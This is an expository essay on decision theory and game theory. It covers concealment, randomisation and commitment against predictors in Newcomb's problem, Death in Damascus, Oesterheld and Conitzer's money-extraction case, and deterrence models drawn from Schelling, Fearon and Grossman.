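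Hiding should be compared with the $990,000 expected from open one-boxing only if the agent can still become a one-boxer. If she can, one-boxing openly is much better than hiding. But a convinced follower of causal decision theory may know that she will take both boxes when the time comes. Unless she can change her procedure before the forecast, she should compare hiding with the $11,000 she would otherwise expect. Hiding is then worthwhile, leaving aside its cost, if it raises the probability of a full box above 1 percent.

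John Pollock reached the figure of $501,000 by a different route, in an argument that Neal discusses. Pollock's Predictor bases its predictions on a gene that inclines people towards one box or two, but only until they have completely solved the problem. If the two variants of the gene are equally common, people who have thought the problem through and take both boxes receive $501,000 on average. Their reasoning has made their choice independent of the gene, although they have hidden nothing. Neal objects that rational two-boxers who expect more than $1,000 are not facing Newcomb's problem. One could say the same of an agent who has successfully concealed her procedure. Once the Predictor's accuracy with her is 0.5, evidential decision theory also recommends both boxes.

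### A Predictor that changes the incentives

So far the Predictor has followed a fixed rule and had no stake in the result. Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, assumes that the Predictor loses something whenever its forecast is wrong, and works out how it would respond to an agent who keeps a relevant belief private.

In Weber's game, the Predictor first puts either nothing or the large prize, *R*, in the opaque box. The agent then chooses without seeing which. She believes that, with probability *b*, the Predictor will be able to observe her strategy and change the contents before she gets them. It would then put in *R* if she is certain to take only the opaque box, and nothing if she takes both boxes or chooses at random. Weber stresses that *b* has nothing to do with the Predictor's accuracy.

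By taking one box rather than two, the agent gains *b* × *R* on average and gives up the small prize, *r*. If she is risk-neutral, meaning that she values an uncertain sum at its average, she takes one box when

*b* ≥ *r*/*R*,

which is 0.001 with the usual prizes. A Predictor that knows *b* therefore knows what she will do. It fills the box or leaves it empty accordingly and never makes a mistake. A sceptic, whose *b* is below 0.001, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. Everyone else leaves with a million.

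In an appendix, Weber supposes that the Predictor does not know *b*. It asks the agent to report whether her belief is low (below 0.001) or high, and it fixes in advance how her payoff will depend on the answer:

- It puts *R* in the opaque box whatever she reports.
- If it later observes that she is taking only that box, it leaves *R* there.
- If it observes that she is taking both after reporting a high belief, it empties the box.
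- If it observes that she is taking both after reporting a low belief, it imposes a penalty. Weber pictures a box that is likely to explode when she opens it.

The penalty is *r*/*b*ₘᵢₙ − *R*, where *b*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest belief that any agent might hold. If *b*ₘᵢₙ is 0.0001, the penalty is $9 million. Weber concludes that every agent will take one box and will have no objection to reporting her belief truthfully, so that the Predictor again makes no mistakes.

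This result assumes that the agent is risk-neutral and knows the structure of the game. It also assumes that her belief is never zero, that she thinks the Predictor may be able to impose the penalty, and that she tells the truth when lying would give her the same payoff.

With the payoffs as Weber states them, however, a sceptic does better by lying. Take an agent with *b* = 0.0005. If she reports a high belief and then takes both boxes, she avoids the penalty, and her expected payoff is

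$1,000 + 0.9995 × $1,000,000 = $1,000,500.

That is $500 more than she gets by taking one box. The Predictor can remove the temptation by imposing the penalty on anyone it observes taking both boxes, whatever she reported. Every agent then takes one box and receives a million, whatever she reports. The Predictor can forecast this correctly without using the reports or learning *b*, because the penalty has made *b* irrelevant to her choice.

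In this corrected version, the sceptic profits from her privacy. A Predictor that knew her belief would leave the box empty, and she would get $1,000. Since this Predictor does not know her belief, it puts $1 million in every box and relies on the threat of the penalty. The Predictor in the original problem cannot threaten a penalty.

Weber describes two options for a Predictor that cannot impose penalties. The first is to leave every opaque box empty, but then the agents with high beliefs lose their million too. This policy is not credible, because if someone did take only the opaque box, the Predictor would want to fill it to make its prediction correct. The second is to rely on what it knows about the population. If beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a Predictor that puts a million in every opaque box is right 99.9 percent of the time. The one agent in a thousand whose belief is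 below the threshold takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000, unless the Predictor gets to change the contents.

Weber also finds that the Predictor cannot be sure of forecasting risk-seekers whose beliefs fall in an intermediate range, even when it knows everything relevant about them. Suppose an agent values money by its square, so that $2 million is worth four times as much to her as $1 million, and *b* is 0.001. If she expects the box to be empty, she takes it alone, in the hope that the Predictor will fill it. If she expects it to be full, she takes both, because the extra $1,000 is worth more to her than the small risk of losing the million. So if she anticipates whether the Predictor will fill the box, she does the opposite of what it predicted, even though she has hidden nothing from it.

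In Nick Bostrom's *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*, the agent is similarly unsure whether the Predictor moves before or after her, but her belief changes with her intentions. If she expects to take both boxes, she has reason to think that the Predictor will move after her, so she should take one. If she expects to take one, she has reason to think that it has already moved, so according to causal decision theory she should go back to taking both. Such an agent could not report her belief to Weber's mechanism, because she has no stable belief.

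Weber's model also may not describe Newcomb's problem at all. In the usual version, nobody can change the contents after the forecast, and an agent who accepts this has a *b* of exactly zero. Weber's mechanism excludes that case. As the lowest possible belief approaches zero, the penalty has to grow without limit, and no penalty will deter an agent who is certain that the Predictor will never be able to impose it.

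## Opponents who gain by guessing right: randomising and secrecy

A one-boxer wants the Predictor to be right about her. In many games, though, an opponent who guesses correctly gains exactly what the agent loses. In matching pennies, for example, each player secretly turns a penny to heads or tails. The opponent wins $1 from the agent if the pennies match, and the agent wins $1 from the opponent if they differ.

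Suppose the agent settles on heads for some reason of her own, and the opponent forecasts such choices with an accuracy of 0.99. On average she gets

0.01 × $1 − 0.99 × $1 = −$0.98.

If she tosses a fair coin instead, and the opponent cannot predict how it will land, the pennies match half the time whatever the opponent does. She breaks even on average, and announcing beforehand that she will toss a coin would not change that.

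She does need a fair coin to break even on average. If she plays heads with probability *h* and the opponent knows *h*, it will bet on the likelier side, and she will lose an average of |2*h* − 1| dollars a game. With a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, that is $0.20 a game.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that fixed odds can protect a player in this way in every two-player game with finitely many options where one side's gain is the other's loss. Let U(*x*, *y*) be the agent's average payoff when she plays the mixed strategy *x* and her opponent plays *y*. According to his minimax theorem,

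max over *x* of [min over *y* of U(*x*, *y*)] = min over *y* of [max over *x* of U(*x*, *y*)].

On the left side, the agent has to reveal her odds first and the opponent picks its best reply. On the right side, the opponent has to reveal its odds first. Because the two sides are equal, an agent who uses the best odds loses nothing by revealing them first. In matching pennies, both sides are zero. If neither player could randomise, they would be −$1 and $1, since whoever showed a penny first would lose. So the agent has to keep the result of her random draw secret, but she can publish the rest of her procedure.

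The theorem is about what she can guarantee, and secrecy may help her do better than that against a weak opponent. If the opponent plays heads too often, she wins more by favouring tails, and then has a reason to hide this. But favouring one side is risky against a near-perfect Predictor, which may notice and exploit it.

### Forecasting the odds and forecasting the draw

The distinction between odds and draw matters in rock-paper-scissors just as it does in a penalty kick. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, imagine a robot that uses an internal random number generator to play each move one-third of the time. An opponent who pays to learn the robot's odds gains nothing, but one who learns the draw wins every round. (Their main interest is in trust, where an unpredictable draw can do harm.)

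The same example shows that the timing of the draw matters. Suppose the robot's owner instead has three robots, one for each move, and picks one at random. The overall odds are the same as before, but an opponent who examines the chosen robot knows its move. An agent who tosses a coin before a brain scan and remembers the result makes the same mistake, and she should toss it after the scan instead.

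*How to formalize predictors*, a forum post, distinguishes three things a Predictor could learn about someone who tosses a coin: the odds, the actual draw, or, in between, an independent sample with the same odds. Simulating the agent with a simulated coin would give such a sample. The table applies this to matching pennies, assuming that a Predictor with one sample guesses that the draw will match it.

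| What the Predictor learns | Agent's average result with a fair coin | With a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The odds | $0 | −$0.20 |
| One independent sample | $0 | −$0.04 |
| The draw | −$1 | −$1 |

With many samples, the Predictor can estimate the odds, so the values in the second row approach those in the first. Knowing the odds or seeing any number of independent samples doesn't help it predict a fair coin.

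It is harder to say which devices are safe. Neal describes someone who decides according to whether the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She probably doesn't know the answer until she works it out, so the result seems random to her. But a Predictor could do the same sum by simulating her thoughts, or by knowing her rule and looking up her number in a phone book. A detailed enough simulation might even include her hand and an ordinary coin, and so predict the toss. A quantum device would be safer, if its results are unpredictable in principle.

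### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced a deadlier game of this kind into decision theory. An agent in Damascus learns that Death, a very good Predictor, has forecast where she will be tomorrow and will be waiting for her there. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, and she survives only if Death has gone to the other city.

If she decides to stay in Damascus, she has reason to think that Death will be there and that she should flee to Aleppo, and the reverse holds if she decides to flee. As Arbital's *Death in Damascus* points out, either decision looks like a mistake as soon as she notices that she has made it. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) calls this a problem of decision instability. The philosopher James Joyce developed one response for causal decision theory, in which she keeps revising her probabilities until neither city looks better than the other.

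Yudkowsky and Soares follow this process in a case where survival is worth $1,000 to her and fleeing costs $1. She ends up 50.05 percent confident that Death will be in Damascus. Staying and fleeing then both seem to be worth $499.50. Someone offers her, for $1, a coin whose outcome Death cannot predict. She calculates that using it is worth $498.50, so she refuses. But Death is a perfect Predictor in this version, so she is certain to die without the coin, when using it would have given her a 50 percent chance of surviving.

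Arif Ahmed's 2014 article "Dicing with Death" uses a similar offer to object to causal decision theory. In Schwarz's summary, also called *Dicing with death*, the agent can pay a small fee to let an unpredictable coin choose the city, which reduces her chance of dying from about 1 to ½. If she is undecided, causal decision theory seems to recommend not paying, because she already thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) shows with a formal model that evidential decision theory recommends the coin.

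The agent in this story is uncertain about her own choice, but this doesn't protect her if Death can forecast how she will resolve it. The coin protects her because it makes Death uncertain too. She has an even chance even if Death foresaw that she would buy the coin.

Causal decision theorists can answer that, wherever Death has gone, the coin does not improve an agent's chances of avoiding Death if she is already equally likely to pick either city. That would be a good reason to refuse the coin if she thought her choice was independent of Death's forecast, but in the story she has strong evidence that it is not. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* defends causal decision theory by examining the two unusual features of Ahmed's case, Death's fantastic predictive power and the costly random device. Levinstein and Soares think the case shows that the theory leaves out some of the ways outcomes may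 depend on an agent's decision, which functional decision theory is meant to include.

### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which the agent can walk away, whereas Death's victim has to go to one of the two cities. A seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and at first the buyer has no random device whose output she cannot predict.

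Whichever box he buys, there is only a 25 percent chance that it contains the money. On average he makes

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

Under evidential decision theory, he should therefore buy nothing, but under causal decision theory he should buy a box. The contents are already fixed, and at least one box must contain $3, because the seller cannot have predicted that he would buy both. So his probabilities of finding money in the two boxes must add up to at least 1, and at least one box must have a probability of ½ or more. By his calculation, that box is worth at least $1.50, for an expected profit of at least $0.50. Once he has chosen it, he realises that it is probably empty and regrets the purchase.

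The seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability ½ + ε, she can profit by offering any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). A seller who is right 51 percent of the time could offer $2.03. The buyer would expect at least $1.015 from one of the boxes, but would find about $0.995 on average in the one he bought.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she lets the buyer pay $0.20 to cancel the offer. He knows that he would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he expects to lose $0.25 on average from that purchase. So he pays the $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

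If the buyer in the original game chose a box by tossing a fair coin that the seller could not forecast, he would have at least an even chance of finding $3 and would make $0.50 on average at the seller's expense. But causal decision theory never requires him to use the coin. At most, it allows him to toss it to break a tie when he is indifferent between the boxes. If he breaks ties alphabetically instead, he follows the theory equally well and remains predictable. If one box always contains an extra cent, he may not be indifferent at all.

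The seller can also punish him for randomising, by removing all the money if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing it openly then loses him $1, the price of an empty box. Under causal decision theory this counts against tossing, because the toss causes the boxes to be empty, so he goes back to choosing without the coin and losing $0.25 on average. He would gain by hiding this part of his procedure. If he could toss the coin in his pocket, the seller would leave the money in place, and he would make at least $0.50 on average.

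This is consistent with the minimax theorem. Letting the seller empty the boxes changes the game, and the most the buyer can now guarantee himself is $0, by refusing to buy, which he can do openly. The secret toss earns him more only because the seller follows a fixed rule and doesn't notice the toss.

A milder seller might leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomise. He may then suspect this and refuse to buy, and so avoid a loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that she could raise the prize until even a small chance of finding it tempted him. They see no reason why predicting that someone will flip a coin should be harder than predicting any other decision.

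### Defending the buyer

Most people are somewhat predictable even when they try not to be, though defenders of causal decision theory might deny that anyone could predict such a buyer. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61 percent more often than it lost. A seller could fully predict a deterministic computer program if they knew its code. If causal decision theory applied only to unpredictable agents, it could not be used to advise such a program.

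Supporters of the theory could also reply that it was never meant for cases like these, but this is awkward because they often use Newcomb's problem to explain what is distinctive about it. They could also accept the losses and question whether being exploitable shows that an agent is irrational. But many of them accept expected utility theory partly because agents who violate it can be led into sure losses, so they would need to explain why the same kind of argument fails here.

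Some philosophers have modified the theory to require that a choice be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent knows they will make it. This doesn't help the buyer in the original game. If he knows he will take the first box, the second looks better, and if he knows he will take neither, both look worth buying. If he can flip a coin that the seller can't predict, choosing each box half the time is ratifiable and earns him money. But if the seller leaves the boxes empty for anyone she expects to randomise, he again has no ratifiable option.

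A more promising change is to let the buyer use several probability distributions, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is. He judges each purchase by the distribution that makes it look worst, so he buys nothing. He can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that gives him $1,000 more on every distribution. The drawback is that he sometimes refuses two bets even though one of them must win, which an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would not do here.

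Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the case devastating for orthodox causal decision theory. That seems right for buyers who know they are predictable and have no safe coin. The case does less damage to the cautious version, which protects the buyer without secrecy and keeps the argument for two-boxing.

### Tossing a coin in Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can gain from a correct forecast, so it is less obvious why she would want to randomise. She clearly would not want to under Nozick's rule, which leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who chooses at random. If the Predictor foresaw that she would toss a fair coin, she would get nothing half the time and $1,000 the other half.

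Without that rule, her expected winnings depend on how the Predictor responds to the probabilities she chooses. Neal imagines that half of all participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A Predictor that can tell the groups apart, and forecasts the likelier choice for each, is right 80 percent of the time. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can infer that her opaque box is full, whichever choice her random device then selects, so she will receive $1,000,200 on average.

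She could do slightly better by moving her odds closer to even. If the Predictor fills the opaque box for anyone at least as likely to take one box as two, she averages $1,000,500 by flipping a fair coin. *How to formalize predictors* mentions another rule, under which the Predictor fills the box unless the agent is certain to take both. Every increase in her probability of two-boxing, short of certainty, then earns her a little more on average, so she can get as close to $1,001,000 as she likes but has no best policy.

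Such gains come from sudden jumps in the Predictor's response. Scott Aaronson has proposed a Predictor that avoids these jumps by filling the opaque box with the same probability that the agent takes only that box. Neither evidential nor causal decision theory then recommends randomising, and the two theories disagree as they do in the original problem. But this Predictor may be right only half the time, since it does not predict the outcome of the agent's randomising.

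Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested a learning program on a version with prizes of $1 and $10. Their Predictor knows the agent's probability of taking one box, and its chance of forecasting one box rises linearly with that probability. The accuracy threshold for prizes in this ratio is again 0.55. One-boxing is best above it, two-boxing is best below it, and every mixture of the two pays an average of $5.50 at exactly 0.55. The program, which compares whole policies, found the best policy at each level of accuracy.

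A more general result comes from Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. Let *p* be the probability that the agent takes both boxes, and let *q*(*p*) be the probability that the Predictor forecasts two-boxing for someone with those odds. (This *q*(*p*) is different from the accuracy *q*.) If *x* is the small prize and *z* the large one, her average payoff is

*xp* + *z*(1 − *q*(*p*)).

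Raising *p* slightly earns her more of the small prize but may cost her some of the large one. The two effects balance when

*q*′(*p*) = *x*/*z*,

where *q*′(*p*) is the rate at which the chance of a two-boxing forecast rises with *p*. With the usual prizes, *x*/*z* is 0.001. If *q*′(*p*) is always greater than this, she should never take both boxes, and if it is always smaller, she should always take both.

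A policy that satisfies the equation is best only if *q*(*p*) curves upwards at that point, so that each further increase in *p* is riskier than the last. Sjölander does not state this condition. If *q*(*p*) curves downwards there, the policy is worse than those on either side of it.

Neal has an example in which the best policy really is a mixture. A Predictor that can't simulate the agent perfectly runs three simulations and goes with the majority. Neal assumes that the simulated participants use the same odds as the real one, but that each has its own independent draw. The Predictor forecasts two-boxing if at least two of the three simulations take both boxes, so

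*q*(*p*) = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³,

and *q*′(*p*) is 6*p*(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 0.001 gives a *p* of about 0.00017. The agent should take one box with a probability of about 0.99983 and both boxes otherwise. A single simulation that takes both boxes does no harm if the other two take one, so she can occasionally collect the extra $1,000 at very little risk. This policy pays $1,000,000.08 on average, eight cents more than always taking one box.

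The table compares several ways a Predictor might respond to the agent's odds. Except in Neal's case, the figures are calculated from the standard prizes.

| When the Predictor forecasts two-boxing | Best probability of taking both boxes | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One independent sample takes both | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| Either of two independent samples takes both | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| Both of two independent samples take both | 0.0005 | $1,000,000.25 |
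| At least two of Neal's three simulations take both | 0.00017 | $1,000,000.08 |
| The agent is likelier to take both than one | 0.5 | $1,000,500 |
| The agent is certain to take both | No best value | Just under $1,001,000 |

These figures are for policies, which are chosen on the assumption that the prediction will depend on them. Sjölander takes the viewpoint of a policymaker who could decide how a whole population chooses. A causal decision theorist already facing the boxes would normally ignore the coin and take both. Even an agent who had planned to follow a coin would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes when the coin came up for taking only one, and a Predictor that foresaw this would leave the opaque box empty.

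Neal's case differs because the agent doesn't know whether she is the real participant or one of the three simulations. She gives herself a one-quarter chance of being real, in which case taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree. Neal shows that, at the odds above, her expected gain from taking one box equals her expected loss. Causal and evidential decision theory then agree, and she has no reason to disobey the draw.

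In Neal's case, the agent gains nothing by hiding her odds, because the calculation only works if the simulations share them. But their draws need to be independent of hers. If all three simulations reproduced her draw, she would find the opaque box empty every time she took both boxes, and her best policy would be to always take only the opaque box.

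## Deterrence against a predictor and against an opponent who must guess

In matching pennies, the agent loses when the opponent guesses right, but a retaliator benefits from being predicted, because an attacker who foresees the punishment stays away. Most of the theory of deterrence, however, deals with attackers who have to guess whether they will be punished, and a defender can sometimes gain by keeping them unsure. To make the two situations easier to compare, this section uses the same payoffs for both, in a simple illustrative model that does not come from the literature.

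### A model of attack and retaliation

The defender loses D = 100 if it is attacked, and a further C if it then retaliates. The attacker gains 50 if the defender does nothing and loses 150 if the defender retaliates.

| | Defender would not retaliate | Defender would retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | Attacker gains 50, defender loses 100 | Attacker loses 150, defender loses 100 + C |
| **No attack** | Neither gains or loses | Neither gains or loses |

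Retaliators accept the extra loss C, which is 300 unless stated otherwise. Whether accepting this loss is rational is a separate question from whether being a retaliator is beneficial.

If the attacker thinks that the defender will retaliate with probability *r*, it expects an attack to bring in

50 × (1 − *r*) − 150 × *r* = 50 − 200*r*.

It therefore attacks when it puts the probability of retaliation below 25 percent, and holds back when it puts it above.

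### When the attacker has to guess

Suppose the attacker knows how common retaliators are but cannot tell them from other defenders. If 40 percent of defenders are retaliators, the attacker would lose 30 on average by attacking, so it attacks nobody. This pooling protects non-retaliators. A non-retaliator would lose 100 if the attacker recognised it, so concealment is worth 100 to it. It doesn't have to convince anyone that it in particular would retaliate.

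Retaliators provide this protection but gain no more from it than non-retaliators do, and they may do worse. If one attacker in a hundred is reckless and attacks regardless, a retaliator expects to lose 0.01 × 400, or 4, and a non-retaliator only 1. A defender that could choose its disposition unseen would then prefer not to retaliate. But if enough defenders made that choice, the share of retaliators would drop below a quarter and the attacker would no longer be deterred.

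If 10 percent are retaliators, for example, an attack gains 30 on average, so the attacker attacks everyone. Non-retaliators lose 100 whether or not they hide. Retaliators lose 400, but they would lose nothing if the attacker knew they would retaliate, so they now have a strong reason to be open.

### Silence as evidence of weakness

If retaliators can prove what they are, an attacker can infer that a defender who offers no proof is not a retaliator. Economists worked out the general form of this inference for sellers who know more than their customers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of apples in closed boxes who may withhold information about the contents but cannot lie. Buyers know that a box can hold up to 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. If he says there are at least six, they conclude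 there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. So he does best to state the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, similarly found that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product.

When more than a quarter of defenders are retaliators, the retaliators in the model don't need to prove what they are, because nobody attacks them anyway. A few bolder attackers change this. Suppose that 40 percent of defenders are retaliators and that one attacker in ten would gain 450, rather than 50, from an unpunished attack. Such an attacker holds back only if it thinks retaliation is more than 75 percent likely, so it attacks defenders it cannot tell apart. A retaliator then expects to lose 0.1 × 400, or 40, and can avoid this loss by proving that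 it would retaliate. Once all the retaliators have done so, every attacker knows that the silent defenders are safe to attack. Silence then no longer protects a non-retaliator, and its expected loss rises from 10 to 100.

Grossman's result depends on claims that others can easily check, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor's assertion that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world is much harder to check, and a government's promise to answer any invasion with war seems closer to the doctor's assertion. Grossman also considers sellers who cannot prove quality but can offer a warranty against breakdown, and finds that buyers distrust a seller who offers less than a full warranty. A defender could likewise pledge something that it would forfeit if it failed to retaliate. If the pledge is worth more than C, though, even a defender that would otherwise have done nothing loses less by retaliating,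 so the pledge turns it into a retaliator.

### Declarations and costly signals

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why governments don't tell each other what they would fight for, when doing so could spare both the losses of a war. In his model, state A seizes part of what is in dispute, and state B either gives way or fights. A does not know how much B would lose by fighting. Suppose B can first make an announcement, and loses nothing by making it. If A took less after a firm announcement than after a mild one, B would make the firm one however unwilling it was to fight. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement, and the risk of war is the same as if B had kept quiet.

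Fearon finds this pattern in July 1914. Russian officials told Germany that they would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia, but German leaders expected "blustering" from St Petersburg and discounted the warnings. The German chancellor did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he hid how firmly he supported Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. The British foreign secretary may not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning. The chancellor's secrecy therefore also deprived him of information he badly needed.

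A signal can be informative if sending it involves a greater loss than an irresolute state would accept. Fearon mentions building weapons, mobilising troops and making promises that a leader's public would punish him for breaking. In the model, when fewer than a quarter of defenders are retaliators, a non-retaliator would accept a loss of up to 100 to pass for one, and a retaliator would accept a loss of up to 400 to be recognised. A signal that involves a loss between 100 and 400 therefore separates them. If the loss is less than 100, both types are willing to send the signal and the attacker learns nothing. But even an informative signal involves a substantial loss for the sender, and some of the most convincing ones are dangerous. Mobilisation may show resolve because it could start the war it is meant to prevent.

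Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions for war, such as private information, are necessary but not sufficient, and that the outbreak of any particular war is partly random. A defender that relies on concealment should expect some attackers to guess wrong.

### Fighting for a reputation

A defender that faces many attackers in turn can also deter later ones by fighting early ones. David Kreps and Robert Wilson analysed this in 1982 with the example of an established firm that faces a series of possible competitors. Each competitor sees how the firm treated those before it, and there is a small chance that the firm likes to fight. Even a firm that dislikes fighting would therefore fight an early entrant, to avoid showing that it is weak. The early competitors anticipate this and stay out. A weak firm begins to give way only when few competitors remain.

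In the deterrence model, a non-retaliator that fights the first attacker loses 300 and saves 100 for every later attack it prevents. Ignoring any delay, fighting is worthwhile only if it prevents more than three later attacks. If C were 10,000, it would have to prevent more than a hundred, so reputation poorly explains why anyone would answer an attack with a ruinous war. It explains small fights better. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) credit game theory with showing why a reputation is worth fighting for, and note that Hobbes thought men used violence over trifles for the sake of reputation. Fearon adds that a small nation may fight a losing war to become known as hard to subjugate, and gives Finland's war against the Soviet Union as a possible example.

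### Threats that leave something to chance

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) describes a threat that works even though the threatener would not choose to carry it out. The threatener creates a risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. For example, when a crisis puts two nuclear powers on alert, a false alarm or a panicking officer might start a war that both governments want to avoid. An aggressor who knows this has a reason not to create the crisis, even if he is sure that nobody would deliberately go to war over it.

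Schelling compares Western troops in Europe to a series of trip wires, each connected to a chance mechanism, so that the daily probability of a general war rises as an invader moves from wire to wire. He points out that a country cannot raise the risk just by announcing that it was 2 percent ready for war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. It has to do something that makes everybody less sure of keeping control. Similarly, nobody would believe a person who threatened to tip over a boat he was sitting in, but he may make an impression by rocking it.

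His ideal device is a black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, and with some probability the box starts a total war. The threatener tells the enemy the odds and demonstrates that nothing will stop the box until the enemy complies. Because this box is meant to force the enemy to do something, the daily odds of war must be low enough to give the enemy time to comply. A device meant for deterrence can stay idle until the enemy attacks.

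Suppose a defender in the model has a device that retaliates against an attack with probability 0.3. An attacker that knows this probability expects to lose 10 by attacking, so it holds back, as it would if retaliation were certain. If a reckless attacker attacks anyway, the defender expects to lose 100 + 0.3 × 300, or 190, instead of the 400 it would lose with certain retaliation. If C is 10,000 instead of 300, it expects to lose 3,100 instead of 10,100. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which awarded Schelling the economics prize in 2005, credits him with showing that uncertain retaliation is more credible and more efficient than certain retaliation.

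Uncertainty helps here in a different way from how it protects a non-retaliator in a pool. Schelling's threatener publishes the odds and doesn't need to hide how the device works. He only has to make sure that no one can predict or control the draw.

### When the attacker can predict

Now suppose the attacker is a Predictor that forecasts whether this particular defender would retaliate, and attacks if and only if it forecasts no retaliation. Its accuracy *q* is the same for retaliators and non-retaliators. The forecast is about what the defender would do if attacked, so when the Predictor correctly forecasts retaliation, it doesn't attack and the forecast is never tested. This assumes that the attacker always acts on its forecast, although an attacker that knew the forecast might be wrong could discount it.

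A retaliator suffers an attack only when the Predictor misjudges it, so its expected loss is (1 − *q*)(D + C). A non-retaliator suffers one whenever the Predictor judges it correctly, so its expected loss is *q*D. Being a retaliator pays when

(1 − *q*)(D + C) < *q*D,

which is the same as

*q* > (D + C)/(2D + C).

| Cost of retaliating (C) | Accuracy above which being a retaliator pays | Retaliator's expected loss at *q* = 0.99 | Non-retaliator's expected loss at *q* = 0.99 |
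|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.80 | 4 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 0.990 | 101 | 99 |

With C at 10,000, the threshold is about 0.9902, so a Predictor that is right 99 percent of the time is not quite accurate enough. In general, being a retaliator is better if C is less than D × (2*q* − 1)/(1 − *q*). At an accuracy of 90 percent, retaliating may hurt the retaliator up to 8 times as much as the attack itself. The limit rises to 98 times at 99 percent and 998 times at 99.9 percent.

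A retaliator expects to lose 4 both against the Predictor and in the pool where one attacker in a hundred is reckless. A non-retaliator expects to lose 1 in that pool but 99 against the Predictor. The Predictor removes the benefit that non-retaliators got from other defenders' willingness to fight. The number of retaliators no longer matters to a defender, because the attacker responds to what it expects that particular defender to do.

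When retaliators are rare and the attacker has to guess, a retaliator must spend at least 100 on a signal that others will not copy, whereas the Predictor recognises a retaliator 99 percent of the time without any signal. If C is high, a retaliator may still want to help the Predictor examine it. With C at 10,000, raising the Predictor's accuracy about retaliators from 0.99 to 0.995 would halve the retaliator's expected loss, from 101 to 50.5.

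### What concealment is worth against a Predictor

As with the two boxes, concealment matters only if it makes the forecast less accurate. If a non-retaliator can make the Predictor no more accurate than a coin toss, its expected loss falls from 99 to 50. With C at 300, the same concealment would raise a retaliator's expected loss from 4 to 200. A defender that could become a retaliator therefore gains less from hiding than from switching, much like a two-boxer who could become a one-boxer. A non-retaliator's disguise would have to work more than 96 percent of the time for it to do better than an open retaliator.

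When retaliation is ruinous, however, hiding looks better than open retaliation. With C at 10,000, an open retaliator expects to lose 101, while a non-retaliator that hides well enough that the Predictor can only toss a coin expects to lose 50. Schelling's device can reduce the expected loss further. Suppose the device retaliates with 30 percent probability, and the Predictor recognises a defender that has it 99 times out of 100, and otherwise takes the defender for a non-retaliator and attacks. The defender then expects to lose 0.01 × 3,100, or 31. So even when certain retaliation is too harmful to commit to against a fallible Predictor, committing to a chance of retaliation may still be worthwhile.

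But the device is useless if the Predictor can forecast the draw. The Predictor would attack on the 70 percent of occasions when the device was not going to retaliate, and the defender would lose 70 on average. A defender who was certain to retaliate would lose nothing to a perfect predictor.

Suppose a defender would fight today to build a reputation that frightens off later attackers. The Predictor forecasts that it will fight and leaves it alone, whatever its motive. But if all the later attackers are Predictors too, they can forecast each reaction directly and don't need to look at the defender's record. The defender then has nothing to gain from a reputation, so unless it has some other reason to fight, the Predictors will forecast that it won't.

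The model leaves out two complications. First, an attacker may be able to choose the size of its attack, as state A does in Fearon's model when it decides how much to seize. If A knows everything about B, it takes as much as B will give up without fighting, so B loses whatever A's uncertainty might have let it keep. Second, the defender may also be able to predict the attacker. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers agents that can read each other's source code and finds no obvious winner. A victim that visibly refuses to give in might discourage the threat, but a threatener that visibly commits itself might equally make the victim give in. The essay also reports an argument that the worse predictor may have the advantage, because the better predictor can verify its commitments. A retaliator facing a Predictor has this advantage in the model, since it fixes its response and the attacker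 adjusts.

### Hiding will, capability and location

A government may hide its willingness to retaliate, its capability (what weapons it has and how well they work) or the location of its defences. Much of the literature on military secrecy concerns secrets other than willingness to retaliate. A Predictor that can forecast a government's choices does not necessarily know its capability or where its defences are.

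The Predictor most directly defeats a government's attempts to hide its willingness to retaliate. Whether the government would retaliate is a choice, even if the occasion never arises, and the Predictor forecasts choices.

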